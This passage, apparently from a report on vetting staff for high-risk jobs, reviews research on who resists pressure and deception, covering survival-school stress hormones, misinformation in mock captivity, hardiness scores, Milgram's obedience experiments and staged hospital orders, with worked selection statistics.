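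Trainees know they are in an exercise, but their bodies react strongly. Morgan and colleagues report that the stress hormones cortisol and norepinephrine rise higher than they do in many real dangers, such as a first skydive or a first night landing on an aircraft carrier.

### Cortisol and neuropeptide Y

Cortisol levels vary with the time of day, so a fair comparison needs samples from the same hour. *The catecholamine neurotransmitter precursor tyrosine increases anger*, a survival-school study, found that trainees' salivary cortisol was higher after each of two interrogations than at the same hour in the classroom week. By the last morning of captivity, it no longer differed significantly from the baseline. A single sample is therefore of limited use to an assessor, since the same trainee could look alarmed or calm depending on when it was taken.

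Neuropeptide Y (NPY) is a small signalling molecule that seems to restrain the stress response once it has started. It rises within hours of interrogation, according to the medical review *To Predict, Prevent, and Manage Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD)*. Most Special Forces soldiers who had received resilience training had much higher NPY levels than other soldiers. The training may have raised their NPY, or special forces may tend to pick people who produce a lot of it.

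In a 2001 study of 44 trainees, Morgan's group compared these hormones with performance. *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* (Jones, Smith and colleagues, 2022) reports that performance correlated 0.58 with NPY and 0.45 with cortisol. With a sample of 44, the true correlation with NPY could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.75. Trainees who performed better tended to have more cortisol, even though it is a stress hormone.

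These correlations are large by the standards of personnel testing, but they are very hard to use for hiring. The NPY result concerned the change between a sample taken when people were calm and one taken under stress. To measure that change, an employer would have to put applicants under stress, and could then observe their behavior directly.

More recent work has taken the sample before the stress. In *Relationship between salivary neuropeptide Y and performance under stress*, Jones, Murgatroyd and colleagues (2026) collected saliva from British police firearms officers an hour before a shooting test that they had to pass to stay on a selection course. NPY levels correlated 0.71 with their scores. However, only 13 officers gave usable samples, and they all scored between 92 and 100 percent, so the study compared only very good shots. NPY levels in saliva taken on an ordinary training day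 four weeks later correlated only 0.15 with their scores. An employer who took saliva at a routine medical would get something closer to the second sample.

In the largest relevant study, Farina and colleagues (2019) took fasting blood samples from 800 US special-forces candidates at the start of their selection course. According to Jones and colleagues' review, the blood measures only weakly predicted who was selected. This is probably the best available guide to what a blood test could contribute to vetting, but it concerns getting through a course rather than resisting an interrogator.

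### Dissociation and conduct under interrogation

Dissociation means feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings, as if events were unreal or happening to someone else. Eid and Morgan (2006) studied it in 56 members of the Norwegian navy who went through a mild interrogation and then a harsher mock captivity. Independent experts rated them from 0 to 5 on how closely they followed strict rules on what they could disclose, and on how well they controlled their posture and body language. Those with more symptoms of dissociation performed worse, according to a review by Jones and colleagues.

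Few studies come this close to measuring resistance to pressure. As in the OSS Stress Interview, the correct action was clear in advance. But participants described their own symptoms afterwards, and how well they thought they had done may have affected what they remembered. The ratings also combined what people said with how they held themselves, although only what they said could have revealed a secret.

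People who reported more dissociation after the mild interrogation also reported more after the harsh one. This is encouraging for selection, because an employer could stage a mild test. Morgan, Hazlett and Dial-Ward describe similar findings in US soldiers. Those with more symptoms before the stress also had more in response to it. They suggest such findings could help employers hire for risky civilian jobs.

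A baseline questionnaire about dissociation would be inexpensive and would not frighten applicants, but they would soon learn not to admit to feeling unreal. Morgan's group also found that dissociative symptoms under stress are extremely common in healthy people, so an employer who rejected everyone with some symptoms would produce many false positives.

### Failing to recognise the interrogator

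In another experiment, Morgan and colleagues (2004) asked over 500 military personnel to identify people who had interrogated them. The New Jersey Supreme Court described the work in *State v. Henderson* (2011), a ruling on eyewitness evidence available on FindLaw. After twelve hours of confinement, participants went through a high-stress interrogation with physical confrontation and a low-stress one without it, each lasting about 40 minutes. A day later, the researchers showed them a line-up. Among those who saw a live line-up, 62 percent correctly identified the low-stress interrogator, but only 30 percent correctly identified the high-stress one.

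Marr, Otgaar and colleagues (2020) object in *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory* that the soldiers had gone without food and sleep for 48 hours, so stress alone may not explain their poor memory. This is a good reason not to apply the 30 percent figure to a rested operator. Hunger and fatigue are a weaker explanation for the gap between the two interrogations, because the participants were hungry and tired for both, though exhaustion may have made the harsher one more damaging to memory.

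Memory researchers disagree about whether stress during an event improves memory for it. In a survey by Marr and colleagues, 78 percent of those who study basic memory processes agreed that it does, compared with 32 percent of eyewitness specialists. Most in both groups rejected the idea that stress affects trained professionals' memory less than other people's. Memory performance in field exercises remains poor. Dolan (2024) reports in *United Nations hostage simulation reveals how biased instructions skew eyewitness identifications* that few participants made correct identifications after a simulated hostage-taking.

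The 2013 experiment is more relevant to resistance than a test of memory for faces, because the researchers deliberately misled trainees. It involved 861 people at the navy's survival school. About an hour after the interrogation, a researcher entered the isolation cells of 85 trainees and gave each a photograph of a man who had not interrogated them. While they looked at it, the researcher asked whether their interrogator had given them food or a blanket, or let them talk to other prisoners. The researcher never said that the man in the photograph was the interrogator.

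After their release, trainees looked at nine photographs, none of which showed anyone who had interrogated them. The researchers warned them that the interrogator might not be there and allowed them to write "not present" or "I don't remember". In a comparison group that nobody had misled, 53 percent still picked someone. Among those who had seen the misleading photograph, 91 percent picked someone, and 65 of the 85 picked the man in it, compared with 13 of the 158 people in the comparison group.

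Other trainees filled in a questionnaire that contained false assumptions. One item asked whether the interrogator had allowed them to make a phone call, then told them to describe the telephone in the room. Of the 372 people who got this version, 98 percent accepted that there had been a telephone, compared with 10 percent of those who got a neutral question. For a weapon, the figures were 27 and 3 percent. Some may have filled in the form as instructed without believing what they wrote, and Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell altered memories from altered beliefs. The photograph result is harder to explain this way, because trainees could easily have said that their interrogator was not there.

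The source of the false information also affected what trainees remembered. The researchers showed some classes a video of a propaganda lecture they had attended in the camp, edited to add weapons. When the staff in the video were strangers, 11 percent of trainees later remembered weapons at the lecture, compared with 51 percent when the staff were instructors they knew.

Dissociation did not predict which trainees would accept the false information, though in the Norwegian study it was associated with worse conduct under interrogation. Like the near-zero correlation between the two OSS interviews, this difference hints that an employer may need separate tests for resistance to pressure and resistance to deception. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies measured different outcomes in different samples. The researchers also exposed each trainee to only one kind of false information,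 so they could not test whether people who accepted one kind would have accepted another.

### Hardiness in special-forces candidates

Questionnaires are the easiest measure to collect before candidates face any stress. Psychologists use "hardiness" to mean a tendency to stay committed, feel in control of events and treat difficulty as a challenge. Bartone, Roland, Picano and Williams (2008) measured hardiness in 1,138 men entering the US Army's Special Forces assessment and selection course and recorded who graduated. According to the review by Jones and colleagues, the probability of graduating rose by about 3.3 percent for each extra point of hardiness.

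That figure could mean two things. It may be a 3.3 percent rise in the odds of graduating, which is how studies of this type usually express their results, or it may be a rise of 3.3 percentage points, which would be a much larger effect. Suppose that half the candidates graduate, and that the hardiness scores of graduates and non-graduates follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, σ, of 6 points. If the logarithm of the odds rises by β for each point, the two groups' averages differ by βσ², and the share of the two curves that overlaps is

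2Φ(−βσ/2),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. A 3.3 percent rise in the odds makes β about 0.033. A rise of 3.3 percentage points, for a candidate with an even chance of passing, makes it about 0.13.

| | 3.3% rise in odds | 3.3-point rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the groups' average scores | 1.2 points | 4.8 points |
| Overlap between the groups' scores | 92% | 69% |
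| Chance that a random graduate outscores a random non-graduate | 55% | 71% |
| Future graduates among the lower-scoring 500 of 1,000 candidates | 231 | 173 |

The third row shows the same kind of accuracy index that the National Research Council set at 0.90 for its hypothetical polygraph. On the more likely reading, hardiness scores 0.55, compared with 0.50 for guessing. An army that rejected the half of its candidates who scored lower on hardiness would lose 231 of the 500 who would have graduated.

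Evidence from other courses also favours the smaller effect. Gayton and colleagues (2015) found no relationship between hardiness and success among 95 applicants to an Australian special-forces unit. Gucciardi and colleagues (2015) found none among 115 candidates on another Australian course, although a questionnaire on "mental toughness" did predict who passed. Studies of this size would usually miss the small effect but would probably detect the large one. However, Johnsen and colleagues (2013) found that hardiness was the only significant predictor of who completed a 250-kilometre ski march in the Norwegian army, even after accounting for physical fitness.

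Newer studies have not found a much better questionnaire. Gucciardi and colleagues (2021) followed 122 candidates through a three-week Australian course and found a small-to-moderate association between mental toughness and perseverance. In the 2026 police study, officers rated their confidence, anxiety and sense of threat before the shooting test, and none of these ratings was significantly related to their scores. Jones and colleagues reviewed 32 papers from a search that ran to January 2022 and concluded that no single measure predicted performance consistently across different tasks.

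Fitness is a better predictor of who completes these courses. Picano, Roland and colleagues (2017) report in *Assessment of Elite Operational Personnel* that results on ordinary military fitness tests are consistently among the strongest predictors. Intelligence tests also help. The fitness result is unsurprising because the courses are full of loaded marches, but fitness gives little protection against blackmail.

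### From finishing a course to refusing a captor

Often more than half the candidates fail or drop out of special-forces selection. Those who finish have kept going through hunger, exhaustion and lack of sleep, usually while free to quit at any moment. Staff also remove people for breaches of integrity. An employer can reasonably infer that someone who passed has endurance and strong motivation, and endurance matters when an attacker relies on wearing people down.

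Candidates must resist the urge to stop, but an operator who is threatened or deceived usually has to refuse to act. Candidates also succeed partly by doing what instructors demand, day after day, without much explanation. Someone who finds it hard to disobey authority might therefore do very well on such a course and still carry out an improper order from a superior. Whether courses favour such people is unknown, but completing one does not rule out this weakness.

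Motivation may not carry over either. Badly wanting to join the unit helps candidates put up with a great deal, but it would not help a graduate years later if an attacker threatened their child or offered sympathy after a failed promotion.

None of these studies tracked whether graduates later refused a captor, a superior or a persuader. Picano and colleagues, who have worked on such programmes, say that their research has mostly predicted who completes the selection course. They say later performance gets too little attention because psychologists seldom receive data on it and because good measures are hard to devise for rare and complicated jobs. Range restriction adds to the problem.

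The longer history of military testing gives some reason for caution. The review *Psychological Assessment for Military Selection* reports that the British Army's tests in the Second World War predicted success in training, but its psychiatrists' predictions at recruitment did not match later diagnoses of combat exhaustion. In Australia, testing helped cut the share of untrainable recruits from 5 percent to less than 2 percent, but it predicted long-term job performance less well. Uncontrolled differences between jobs may explain much of that weakness, as they did for the OSS.

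Armed forces could get better evidence without waiting for real captures by comparing candidates' selection scores with their conduct in a mock interrogation several years later, judged by raters who did not know the scores. The interrogation would still be an exercise, but the raters would at least be judging resistance.

### The limits of staged fear

The mock prison camp is probably about as frightening as an employer can lawfully make a test. Its interrogations produce hormone levels like those seen in real danger, but trainees know that the instructors are on their side, that the exercise will end within days and that their families are safe. Real captives may have none of these assurances. Trainees may therefore feel realistic fear without facing a realistic choice, because giving up a secret in the exercise harms nobody and protecting it carries little risk.

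Making the choice more realistic would mean hurting people more or deceiving them without their consent. The existing methods are already controversial. Details of the slaps, punches and wall-slamming became public through congressional inquiries into whether survival-school tactics had influenced American practice at Guantánamo Bay. Most civilian employers, including an electricity company hiring for its control room, could not treat applicants this way.

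Employers could stage something milder, at the risk of measuring the wrong thing. In Eid and Morgan's study, dissociation after the mild interrogation was correlated with dissociation after the harsh one, which suggests that a mild test partly predicts how people react to a harsher one. But in the line-up experiment, the same kind of people had much worse memory under high stress than under low stress. An employer who used only the gentler interrogation would have formed much too favourable a view of their memory under threat. Candidates would also talk to one another, so the test may not surprise later groups.

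Much of this criticism does not apply to survival schools, because they exist to train people rather than select them. They draw on the idea of "stress inoculation", that controlled exposure to fear makes later fear easier to handle. An employer who trains everyone does not need to know in advance who is weak. The benefit of training is also easier to test than a selection method, because researchers can randomly assign people to training or no training and compare the full groups, rather than follow only those who passed.

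The training still has to be hard enough, and Wisén, Larsson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Is conduct after capture training sufficiently stressful?* that instructors need a way to know whether it is. They measured soldiers' cortisol and cognitive performance during an exercise of about 24 hours with staged captures and threatening scenarios. These measurements can help instructors adjust the intensity, but trainees could react strongly without learning to resist anything.

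Trials of mental training have had modest success. Jensen and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 203 US Marine Corps applicants to mindfulness training, general mental-skills training or the usual programme. During a staged ambush, the groups with extra training did 25 to 88 percent better at recalling coordinates and plotting positions, though results on other field tasks were mixed. Jha and colleagues (2020) found that one method of teaching mindfulness reduced soldiers' loss of attention over a demanding five weeks, but the advantage was no longer significant at week ten. In a 2022 review, Jones and colleagues found that such programmes had clearer effects on cognitive tasks than on performance in the field.

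Experience may help more than a short course. Landman and colleagues (2016) tested 59 Dutch police officers in a high-pressure shooting task and found that experience in a specialist arrest unit predicted performance better than personality did. But arrest units choose their members, so selection may explain some of the apparent benefit of experience.

None of these trials measured whether training made people better at refusing. The trainees who picked the wrong man from nine photographs had nearly finished a course that teaches resistance to propaganda and exploitation, and it did not make them immune. But they were exhausted, and the experiment had no untrained group, so they may still have done better than they would have without the course. A survival school could test this by trying the same deception on half of each class before training and on the other half some weeks after, when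 they are fed and rested.

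## Experiments on who refuses a harmful order

In a mock prison camp the interrogator is openly an enemy, and trainees know which secrets to keep. An improper order is harder to recognise when it comes from someone who seems entitled to give it. In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, put 780 volunteers in roughly that position. He mainly studied how the situation affected obedience, but his assistant and several later researchers also gave personality tests to people who had refused and people who had obeyed. Their results are directly relevant to whether an employer could identify in advance the people who would refuse.

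### Milgram's procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment on 40 men aged 20 to 50 who had volunteered for a study of memory. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but was working for Milgram. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would teach and who would learn, and both slips read "Teacher". The experimenter strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room, fixed an electrode to his wrist, and gave the real volunteer a sample shock of 45 volts.

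The volunteer then tested the learner on pairs of words. For each wrong answer he had to press a switch on a shock generator, moving one switch higher each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two were marked only "XXX". The generator was fake, and the learner gave his answers from a script.

At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the volunteer to count silence as a wrong answer and carry on. When a volunteer objected, the experimenter used up to four set replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on", and ended the session if the man still refused after the fourth. The experimenter could not punish anyone for stopping, and the volunteers kept their $4.50 fee whatever they did.

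Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 men went on to 450. Fourteen psychology students who had read a description of the experiment predicted, on average, that 1.2 percent would reach 450. Many of the men who went to the end sweated, trembled or said they disapproved of what they were doing.

Milgram's assistant, Alan Elms, watched about 100 sessions from behind a two-way mirror. In *Obedience Lite*, Elms (2009) recalls that he and Milgram competed to guess who would obey and learned to recognise some tipping points, but "never became fully accurate", even though they were watching each person respond to pressure. An interviewer has much less to go on, because the applicant is not under that pressure during the interview.

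### Changing the situation

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 volunteers in those versions, 323 (44 percent) went to 450 volts, but the rate varied greatly between versions.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else works the switches while the volunteer reads out the words | 37 of 40 |
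| Learner in the next room pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room cries out | 25 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Volunteer holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter is called away and leaves a telephone number | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
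| Volunteer chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 |

These groups are small, so a result of 4 in 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 24 percent. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference as large as 26 versus 4. Milgram assigned people at random within some sets of versions, such as the four that varied the distance to the learner, but he ran the whole series over about ten months.

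The volunteers had no wish to hurt the learner. When they could choose the shock level themselves, 39 of 40 never reached the maximum of 450 volts. Nearly all of them would probably have passed a check for cruelty or a criminal past, and rightly. Yet most similar volunteers went to the maximum when an experimenter told them to, so people can be trustworthy in the sense that clearance rules use without being resistant to pressure.

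In the version with two rebels, the volunteer sat with two other "teachers", both accomplices, who refused to continue. The experimenter then urged the volunteer to carry on without them, and only 4 of 40 went to the end. Later experiments give little support for the idea that a single objecting colleague would protect an organisation from an improper order. Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) included a condition in which volunteers saw one accomplice refuse, and they obeyed as often as those who saw nobody refuse. In a French version, an assistant ran on stage and asked for the experiment to stop because it was immoral. The person in charge dismissed the assistant, and 74 percent of volunteers went to the end, compared with 81 percent without the interruption, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps people need to see two colleagues refuse, or to see a refusal succeed.

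The basic result has held up well. *Doubting the power of prestige* (Grzyb et al., 2025) found obedience close to Milgram's levels, and neither the location nor the framing of the experiment made a significant difference. Milgram's own data point the same way on location, since 19 of 40 people went to the end in a dingy office in Bridgeport. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes another replication, in which people followed harmful orders from a woman as readily as from a man.

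Yet in all 21 versions, some people refused and others obeyed to the end. Since people in the same situation responded differently, something about the individuals must have mattered too, even if it was only their mood that day. An employer would want to know whether a test could have measured it beforehand.

### Testing obedient and defiant volunteers

Elms invited 40 of Milgram's volunteers back to Yale several months after their sessions. He chose 20 who had obeyed fully even though the situation encouraged refusal, and 20 who had refused even though it encouraged obedience. Each volunteer spent about two hours on an interview and personality tests. Elms and Milgram published the results in 1966.

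The main test was the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire psychologists use to look for mental disorders. The obedient and defiant volunteers did not differ significantly on any of its standard scales, or on an extra scale for social dominance. The obedient volunteers scored higher on the F scale, a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes, and the defiant ones scored higher on a scale for social responsibility. A later French paper on personality and obedience reports the social responsibility result the other way round, but Elms ran the tests himself and is the better authority.

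Choosing people from the two extremes should have made any difference in personality easier to see, so the lack of dramatic differences is informative but not conclusive. With 20 people in each group, the usual significance test would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three. The volunteers also took the tests after the experiment, and discovering that they would shock a protesting stranger may have changed how some of them answered questions about authority.

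Psychologist Thomas Blass reviewed the evidence on personality and obedience in 1991. According to *Factors affecting obedience*, a teaching page by Psychology Rocks, the results were contradictory for locus of control, the extent to which people believe their own actions determine what happens to them. Blass reanalysed one older data set and found signs that people who felt in control dropped out earlier. His later review, *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (1999), compared men and women across replications of the standard procedure. All but a couple of studies agreed with Milgram, who found the same obedience rate in women as in men, 26 in 40. Sex is therefore no use as a predictor of who will refuse, and it may also be unlawful for an employer to use it.

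Burger's study was the first close replication of Milgram's experiment in the United States for decades. To satisfy his university's ethics board, he stopped all 70 adult volunteers at 150 volts, where the learner first protests aloud. In the Milgram version that Burger copied, 79 percent of those who passed this point went on to the end, at 450 volts. Seventy percent of Burger's volunteers were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 percent of Milgram's, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the same 79 percent of them had gone on to the end, about 55 percent of Burger's whole group would have done so.

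Burger measured two traits that might predict refusal. One was empathic concern, the tendency to feel for people in trouble. More empathic volunteers hesitated earlier but did not refuse more often. Asking job applicants how bad they would feel about harming someone might therefore help an employer predict who would hesitate, but not who would refuse.

Desire for control was a more promising predictor. Among people who had seen nobody refuse, those who defied the experimenter had a stronger desire to control events than those who obeyed. The difference disappeared among people who had watched someone else refuse. With 70 people split between two conditions, the result could easily be due to chance. Even if it holds, an employer may not welcome the trait. The US Air Force removed an officer from missile duty after he asked how he could know that a launch order was valid.

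Elms objects that Burger's safeguards changed who took part. Burger excluded people who had heard of Milgram's work and people who seemed likely to react badly, and both groups might have refused more often than average. Excluding them may have raised the obedience rate. It may also have made the volunteers more alike and so weakened any correlation with personality, another case of range restriction. Burger's sample shock was also only 15 volts, which is barely noticeable.

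In more recent experiments, people receive the same order many times, so researchers can measure how often each person refuses. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* describes an experiment in which 53 military officer cadets were repeatedly ordered to send shocks to another person. Every cadet refused at least once. In the two halves of the experiment, 62 and 66 percent refused at least a tenth of the time, compared with 75 and 71 percent of civilians in earlier work. Refusing one order in ten is worth little in an operator whose single action could cause a disaster, and only 6 of the 53 cadets refused more than nine times in ten. Officer selection and training had clearly not produced a group that reliably refused, though people who choose a military career may have been more willing to follow orders from the start.

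### Agreeable and conscientious people gave stronger shocks

The most awkward result for employers comes from a French version of Milgram's experiment, which researchers staged as the supposed pilot of a television game show hosted by a weather presenter. A volunteer asked 27 questions, and an unseen contestant, who was actually an accomplice, got 24 wrong. The volunteer had to punish each mistake with a shock 20 volts stronger than the last, up to 460 volts. If the volunteer hesitated, the host insisted on continuing, and as a last resort she asked what the audience would think.

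About eight months later, the researchers telephoned the volunteers with what sounded like an unrelated opinion survey. *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015) analyses the answers of 66 people. The survey included 40 adjectives that people used to describe themselves, which measured the "Big Five" traits psychologists commonly use to summarise personality. The table shows how each measure correlated with the strongest shock a person had delivered.

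| Measure | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.54 |
| Agreeableness | 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.47 |
| Neuroticism | 0.08 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Extraversion | 0.03 | −0.22 to 0.29 |
| Openness | −0.03 | −0.26 to 0.21 |
| Right-wing political views | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.51 |

Bègue and colleagues had predicted the results for conscientiousness and agreeableness. Agreeable people dislike upsetting others and go along with what others expect. Conscientious people have a strong sense of duty and follow the rules. The contestant was behind a closed door, but the host was on stage with the volunteer, so an agreeable person who refused would have had to upset the host face to face.

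Many employers want both traits, because a control room needs staff who follow procedures, turn up on time and cooperate with colleagues. If the French result holds for real orders, an employer who strongly favours these qualities will also hire more people who find it hard to refuse. Hiring careless and quarrelsome people instead would not fix this, because carelessness causes accidents even when nobody is giving improper orders. The sensible response would be to stop treating a high score for conscientiousness as evidence that someone will resist pressure.

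The evidence is too weak to support a stronger conclusion. Judging by the obedience rates in the three versions of the show that the researchers pooled, about 53 of the 69 people they tried to reach had obeyed to the end and about 16 had stopped. The correlations therefore depend largely on how about 16 refusers described themselves over the telephone. The lower limit for agreeableness is barely above zero, and the result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing two predictions.

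Another weakness is that these volunteers completed the personality questionnaire after giving the shocks, whereas an employer measures personality before the behaviour it wants to predict. Volunteers who felt uncomfortable about what they had done might have described themselves as kinder and more dutiful than they otherwise would have. Bègue and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely, since personality is fairly stable and eight months had passed. That is reasonable, but a study that gave the questionnaire first would remove the doubt. Job applicants also have a strong motive to call themselves conscientious, which the survey respondents did not.

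Other findings do not fit well either. Milgram's defiant volunteers scored higher on social responsibility, a trait that sounds much like conscientiousness, though the scales differ. Bègue and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) in which people could disobey an unethical request and report it. None of its standard personality measures distinguished those who obeyed from those who did not.

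The French survey also asked about petitions, demonstrations, strikes and occupations. Bègue and colleagues report that women who had done more of these things, or were more willing to, gave weaker shocks. The correlation was 0.38 among the 31 women and 0.01 among the 35 men. The coding they describe for this scale would imply that activists gave stronger shocks, so they presumably described it the wrong way round. Past behaviour is useful to measure because it is harder to fake than a self-description. But if an employer asked about strikes, applicants would find it hard to believe that it wanted to hire people who had taken part in them.

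### What a correlation of 0.3 buys

Suppose a test's scores correlate 0.3 with resistance, about as strong as the best correlations in the French study. Suppose also that 65 percent of applicants would yield to a particular order, as in Milgram's first version, and that the employer hires only the top fifth of scorers. A simple model gives the share of those hired who would still yield.

Let each applicant have a test score X and a level of resistance R. Both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is r = 0.3. An applicant yields if R falls below a threshold c. As before, Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z.

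Since 65 percent yield, Φ(c) = 0.65, which makes c about 0.385. The top fifth of scorers have X above 0.842, and their average score is

φ(0.842) / 0.2 = 0.280 / 0.2 = 1.40.

Their average resistance is r times that, or 0.3 × 1.40 = 0.42. Hiring only high scorers also shrinks the variance of X, to 1 − 1.40 × (1.40 − 0.842), or about 0.218. The standard deviation of R among those hired is then

√(1 − 0.3² + 0.3² × 0.218) = 0.964.

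Treating their resistance as a bell curve, which is very nearly right, the share who yield is

Φ((0.385 − 0.42) / 0.964) = Φ(−0.036) ≈ 0.49.

If the employer hires 200 of 1,000 applicants, the test reduces the number of hires who would carry out the order from 130 to about 97, which is still about 49 percent of those hired. It also rejects about 247 people who would have refused the order, more than twice as many as the 103 it selects.

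Even if the employer hired only the top 1 percent of scorers, about a third would still yield. A test with a correlation of 0.5 would lower the figure for the top fifth to about 36 percent. If the 0.3 is the correlation with the yes-or-no outcome instead of with underlying resistance, the figure for the top fifth is about 43 percent.

In the same model, if conscientiousness correlated −0.34 with resistance, as the French result suggests, and the employer hired the most conscientious fifth of applicants, about 82 percent of those hired would yield, compared with 65 percent of all applicants. The confidence interval for the correlation gives a range of 71 to 90 percent. These figures deserve little weight, but even the lowest implies that a respectable hiring policy would slightly increase the share of operators who yield.

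Changing the situation can do much more than selecting people by personality. When Milgram's experimenter left the room, the number of participants who obeyed to the end fell from 25 in 40 to 9 in 40, without Milgram having to reject anyone. Bègue and colleagues cite an estimate that the situational effects in his classic experiments amount to correlations of 0.30 to 0.40, which makes them look no stronger than the effect of conscientiousness. But an employer can put every operator in the better situation, whereas a personality test only helps it choose among applicants.

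### Whether the volunteers believed, and whether they obeyed

Milgram's experiments show who refuses a harmful order only if the volunteers thought they were hurting someone. Milgram reported that nearly all of them did, and when he asked how painful the last shocks had been, the average answer was 13.4 on a 14-point scale. But his question implied that the shocks hurt, and such wording can influence answers. When a questionnaire implied that there had been a telephone, most survival-school trainees accepted this, although there had been none. Haslam and colleagues note that many of Milgram's participants seemed sceptical, and that his own notes suggest people found some versions of the experiment hard to take seriously. Tape recordings also show that the experimenter often went beyond his four scripted replies, so some volunteers faced more pressure than others.

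If many volunteers realized the shocks were fake, fewer than 65 percent would have harmed a real learner, and the starting figure in the calculation is too high. Doubt would also make it harder to identify the personality of people who refuse, because someone who goes to 450 volts while suspecting the shocks are fake counts as obedient. It might explain part of the pattern across versions, since a learner in the next room is easier to disbelieve than one whose hand the volunteer is holding, but it does not explain why so many volunteers trembled. Researchers who gave improper orders to nurses at work had less of this problem, because the nurses did not know they were in an experiment.

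Recent work also questions whether the volunteers who seemed to obey were obedient. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy re-examined 136 recordings from four versions close to the original experiment, as Robbins describes in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, to check whether volunteers followed the whole procedure and not just whether they pressed the switch. Those who seemed to obey broke the rules most of the time, according to Petrova (2026) in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*. Some, for example, skipped announcing the voltage. "Obedient" may therefore be a poor description of their behavior. This matters less for an operator in charge of something dangerous, since someone can skip the announcement and still press the switch.

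Open objection is no better as a sign of resistance. PsyPost reports that in an analysis of 117 of Milgram's recordings, both obedient and defiant volunteers tried to resist the experimenter. Those who refused commonly said that they would not want such treatment themselves, or that the learner should decide. An employer who staged an improper order would have to see whether the candidate stopped, not just whether they protested.

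Critics also disagree about why volunteers kept giving shocks. The volunteers may have trusted the experimenter as an expert who had told them that the shocks would cause no lasting damage. Blass showed students part of a film of a volunteer giving shocks and asked them to rank six explanations for his behaviour. The students ranked the experimenter's expertise first and his right to give orders a very close second, though they were onlookers guessing three decades later. The distinction between trusting expertise and obeying authority is important for vetting because relying on a competent expert is normally sensible, and an operator who never did so could not do the job.

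Other scholars argue that the volunteers identified with the experimenter and believed in the research. Le and Caspar (2026), in *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*, call this the engaged followership model, which holds that people who identify more with the experimenter obey more. In support of this, Dolan (2024), in *New psychology research adds another twist to Stanley Milgram's famous obedience findings*, describes studies in which people followed instructions more readily when they thought they were advancing neuroscience than when the subject was social science. Grzyb and colleagues, however, found that the framing of the experiment made no significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people kept obeying because they believed in science. A tie to the learner seems to reduce obedience. The main finding of *Becoming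 a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* is that volunteers who first teach the learner may obey less.

If participants continued because they submit to authority, employers should worry most about submissive applicants, and a test like the F scale might help a little. If they continued because they believed in the project, employers should worry about their most committed staff, at least when a harmful order seems to serve the organisation's purpose. A test for submissiveness would miss those people, and an interview panel would probably favour them.

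## Test orders and mock phishing on working staff

An employer can stage an improper order or a deceptive message during ordinary work, when staff have no particular reason to think it is a test. This avoids much of the doubt that hangs over Milgram's experiments, where volunteers may not have believed the shocks were real. The employer also doesn't have to rely on what people say they would do.

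In *Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links*, Jalali, Bruckes and colleagues (2020) matched survey answers from 397 hospital employees with records of whether they had clicked on a link in a mock phishing email about six weeks earlier. How firmly employees said they intended to follow security policy had no significant relationship with whether they had clicked. Those who reported a heavier workload were more likely to have clicked. The analysis included only about 13 percent of the staff approached, so the results may not hold for the rest.

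### An unknown doctor telephones the ward

The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published the best-known study of a staged order in 1966. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him, and introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

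Hospital rules barred nurses from giving medication on a telephone order, and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list. But 21 of the 22 nurses fetched the drug and set off to give it. A hidden observer stopped them before they reached the patient, and the pills were harmless.

The researchers also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 of them said they would refuse. These were different people from the nurses tested, and most were students, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap between what nurses say they would do and what they do. But people also seem to overestimate how well they would resist in Milgram's experiment. In a 2025 study of 414 adults, participants expected to obey less than other people would, and telling half of them how many of Milgram's participants had obeyed did not significantly change their predictions about themselves.

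About half of the nurses who complied said afterwards that they had not noticed the overdose. The others had noticed, but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Only the second group set aside their own judgment, so only their compliance shows a failure to resist pressure. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when anyone refused. The order was therefore partly routine for them, which makes the result less shocking but probably more relevant to workplaces where people bend rules every day.

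### The same order with a familiar drug

Rank and Jacobson ran a similar test in 1977 with three changes, and only 2 of their 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose.

| | Hofling and colleagues | Rank and Jacobson |
|---|---|---|
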